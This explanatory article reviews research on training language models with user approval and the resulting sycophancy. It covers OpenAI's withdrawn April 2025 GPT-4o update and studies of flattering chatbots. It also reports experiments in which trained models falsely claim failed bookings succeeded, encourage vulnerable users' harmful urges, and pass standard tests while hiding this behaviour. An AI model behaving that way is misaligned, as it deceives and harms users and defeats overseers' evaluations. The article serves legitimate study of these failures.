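*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that learns from users' follow-up messages and doesn't need a stronger model. The model is shown the user's follow-up, and the method recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its earlier answer. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. Once the model is shown the complaint, the extra words become less likely. If a word's probability falls from 20% to 5%, its training signal is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.20), or −1.39, and training makes that word less likely next time, even without the complaint.

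The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's mathematics and coding prompts. The two Olmo models mostly gained less than 2 points. This is better evidence that follow-ups can help, though the original answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes.

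User praise can be an unreliable training signal. Liu and colleagues tried the simplest approach, training Vicuna toward answers that users praised and away from those they criticized. Training on LMSYS conversations left its MT-Bench score unchanged and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. The prompts may be part of the problem. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best written on average, but in LMSYS they were the worst. Many of those LMSYS users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to continue.

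## What models learn when user approval becomes the training signal

Users who praise a chatbot to get it past its safety rules know that their praise is misleading. Most praise is sincere, but it can still reward the wrong thing. For example, a woman who asks whether coffee is bad for her may read two answers closely and still prefer the one that tells her not to worry, even if it is worse for her health. A model trained on many such choices can become sycophantic, pleasing or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

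### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days of releasing it. OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains model updates in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. It then learns by reinforcement from its own answers, scored by several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of users and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

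The account gives no weights for the different signals, but invented numbers show how a modest change in the weights could matter. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell an untested product. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the candid answer earns the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.66. If approval makes up 30%, the flattering answer does, 0.69 to 0.68. Training would then make flattery more likely, even though the flattering answer scores lower on the primary signal, which still makes up 70% of the reward.

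Before launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model, a decision it later said was wrong.

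The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

User approval influenced both the training and the decision to launch. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well in a test of approval, so the A/B test was a poor check for this fault.

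The episode is still limited evidence about user labels. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The added reward came from ratings of single answers rather than pairs, and users who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up might have chosen a candid one if they had seen both. But pairwise preferences are not obviously safer, because OpenAI's A/B tests include side-by-side comparisons and gave no warning of the problem.

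### Experiments on people's preference for sycophantic answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the study's 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't.

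Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Yet the replies affected them in ways they might not have wanted. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflicts with other people, they were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

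Many participants don't seem to have recognised the flattery, since they described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Their preference for the sycophantic chatbot therefore looks more like a mistake than a matter of taste, because someone who wants an impartial opinion would probably not choose a chatbot she knew would take her side whatever she did.

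Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and did not include a neutral one, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of disapproval rather than a liking for flattery. Each person also saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between the two.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The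 participants may have known quite well what they liked, but a company would be mistaken to treat their choices as evidence about the quality of the advice.

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two whose instructions encouraged different degrees of sycophancy. They first measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each version was rated than the accuracy-first one.

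| Version | Right answers under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first version least and rated the other three about equally. If such ratings were the only training signal, they would push a model away from the accuracy-first version and then do little to stop it from becoming extremely sycophantic. The default version was already fairly sycophantic, which may be why extra flattery didn't raise ratings.

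The people in this study never saw the wrong answers, because the accuracy test used different questions. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used, so the less agreeable feedback had no measurable benefit on this fairly easy task.

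### How users rated potentially harmful conversations

Experiments with recruited participants can't show how people rate chatbots in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked at real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The researchers searched for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to let Claude make personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed users' fears that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

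Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. Anthropic says Claude's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

To find out how users felt about the risky conversations, the team analyzed more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI classifier flagged those with moderate or severe potential for harm. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk and across subjects.

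Conversations got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when they showed that the user had already acted on Claude's advice. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Ratings given before the consequences are known can therefore be much too favourable. Collecting ratings later would not always fix this. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs-up ratings than average, probably because those users hadn't realised that the beliefs were false.

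This evidence comes from ordinary chatbot use, but it can't show that the harmful parts of the conversations led to the good ratings. Users chose which conversations to rate, rated each one as a whole, and saw no alternative answers. A user may have liked Claude's patience and given a thumbs-up despite the bad advice.

### Training on simulated approval

To find out what a model learns from such ratings, researchers have to train one on them. Doing this repeatedly with real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it in several rounds on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that trains on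 single answers marked good or bad.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. They gave good ratings when it encouraged these urges, and it learned to do so within a few rounds.

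Not all real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with different proportions of users who would. They described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent people who rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving the others appropriate advice.

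The 2% of users had so much influence because the model could use background details to tell the two groups apart, so it didn't have to give both the same answer. In a vote on a single answer, the 2% would have lost. The majority's ratings rewarded good advice to the majority but had little effect on what the model told the 2%.

The same ability could help the woman with high blood pressure. If her conversation mentions her health, a model can learn to give her a different answer about coffee from the one most people prefer. But a model that adapts to what users reveal about themselves can also learn which of them will reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues therefore see personalisation and hidden harmful behaviour as closely connected.

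The researchers designed the simulated users to give harmful answers good ratings. Their experiments show how training on such ratings can affect a model, but not how many real users would give them. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are far weaker than current ones.

### Training on Arena data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested whether training on data from Arena improves a model in general or only on the kinds of requests that Arena's visitors make. The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena's users. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a test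 of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 70% Arena data, the win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. Most of the gain came from the first 30%. The MMLU score was lowest with 30% Arena data, so there is no clear sign that adding more steadily reduced the model's knowledge.

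The gain may arise partly because Arena's users often ask the same things, so training on earlier prompts prepares a model for later ones. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

Arena objected to the claim that its data can improve a model's performance on Arena by 112%. It correctly pointed out that the researchers had measured the gain on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard results and Arena's rankings, but a correlation across many models doesn't establish how much one specially trained model would gain with real voters.

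The experiment also provides little evidence about sycophancy, because the models learned by imitating answers in the Arena data, not from votes between two answers, and the researchers didn't measure flattery or accuracy under pressure. A short round of training on chat answers is unlikely to add much factual knowledge, so the flat MMLU score isn't surprising either. The result shows that a model can improve greatly on one group's requests without improving elsewhere, which is a milder problem than learning to please users in ways that harm them.

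### Why filtering for attention doesn't help

Cai and Li's filter can't remove a shared preference for flattery or for long answers. If the stronger of the two models is also more flattering, a user who reads every word and consistently prefers to be told she is right will count as highly attentive.

Filtering out careless users can strengthen the bias toward flattering answers. Their random clicks narrow the margin by which flattering answers win, so removing those clicks widens it again. The filter is working as intended, because it recovers what attentive users prefer. Methods that correct for random label error, such as robust DPO, would have the same effect.

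Hired annotators have an advantage over users in judging flattery, though not in judging replies to incomplete prompts, because the flattery isn't aimed at them and the model usually knows nothing about them. Williams and colleagues argue that a model can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas it can adapt its tricks to each user. However, most of Cheng and colleagues' participants were only imagining themselves in someone else's dispute, and they still rated replies that took their side more highly. Annotators told to adopt the user's point of view might do the same.

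### What developers do instead

Developers combine user feedback with other signals. In its 2025 account, OpenAI described rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. It didn't say it would stop using thumbs ratings. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues wrote that developers now often also train on synthetic data generated from written standards like this one, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

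Adding other training signals to user approval doesn't guarantee that they will outweigh it. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select the best. The share of harmful selections changed little as the number of answers to choose from increased. The reward model therefore didn't show the preference for harmful answers that users' ratings had suggested, but it didn't select against them either. The AI grader that decided which answers were harmful was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

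Written standards also need tests to enforce them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update, but OpenAI had no release test for it. After the rollback, the company said it would add one and would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. Under that rule, the experts' unease might have stopped the April update. OpenAI also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback, though these volunteers could also enjoy flattery.

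Sycophancy takes several forms, so a developer who tests for only one could draw the wrong conclusion about another. Naveed and Fain found that their strongly sycophantic version gave in to pressure far more often than the default version. But the default version was slightly more likely to make its feedback more positive when users said they liked a piece of writing.

Standard tests can also miss sycophancy that a model shows only to certain users. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, it scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much. Even when they made up three-quarters of the data, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, while its test scores improved.

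Williams and colleagues had somewhat more success when another AI model removed harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to detect. The researchers recommend closely inspecting suspicious answers from the kinds of conversations the model was trained on, because general tests may never include the details that trigger the behaviour.
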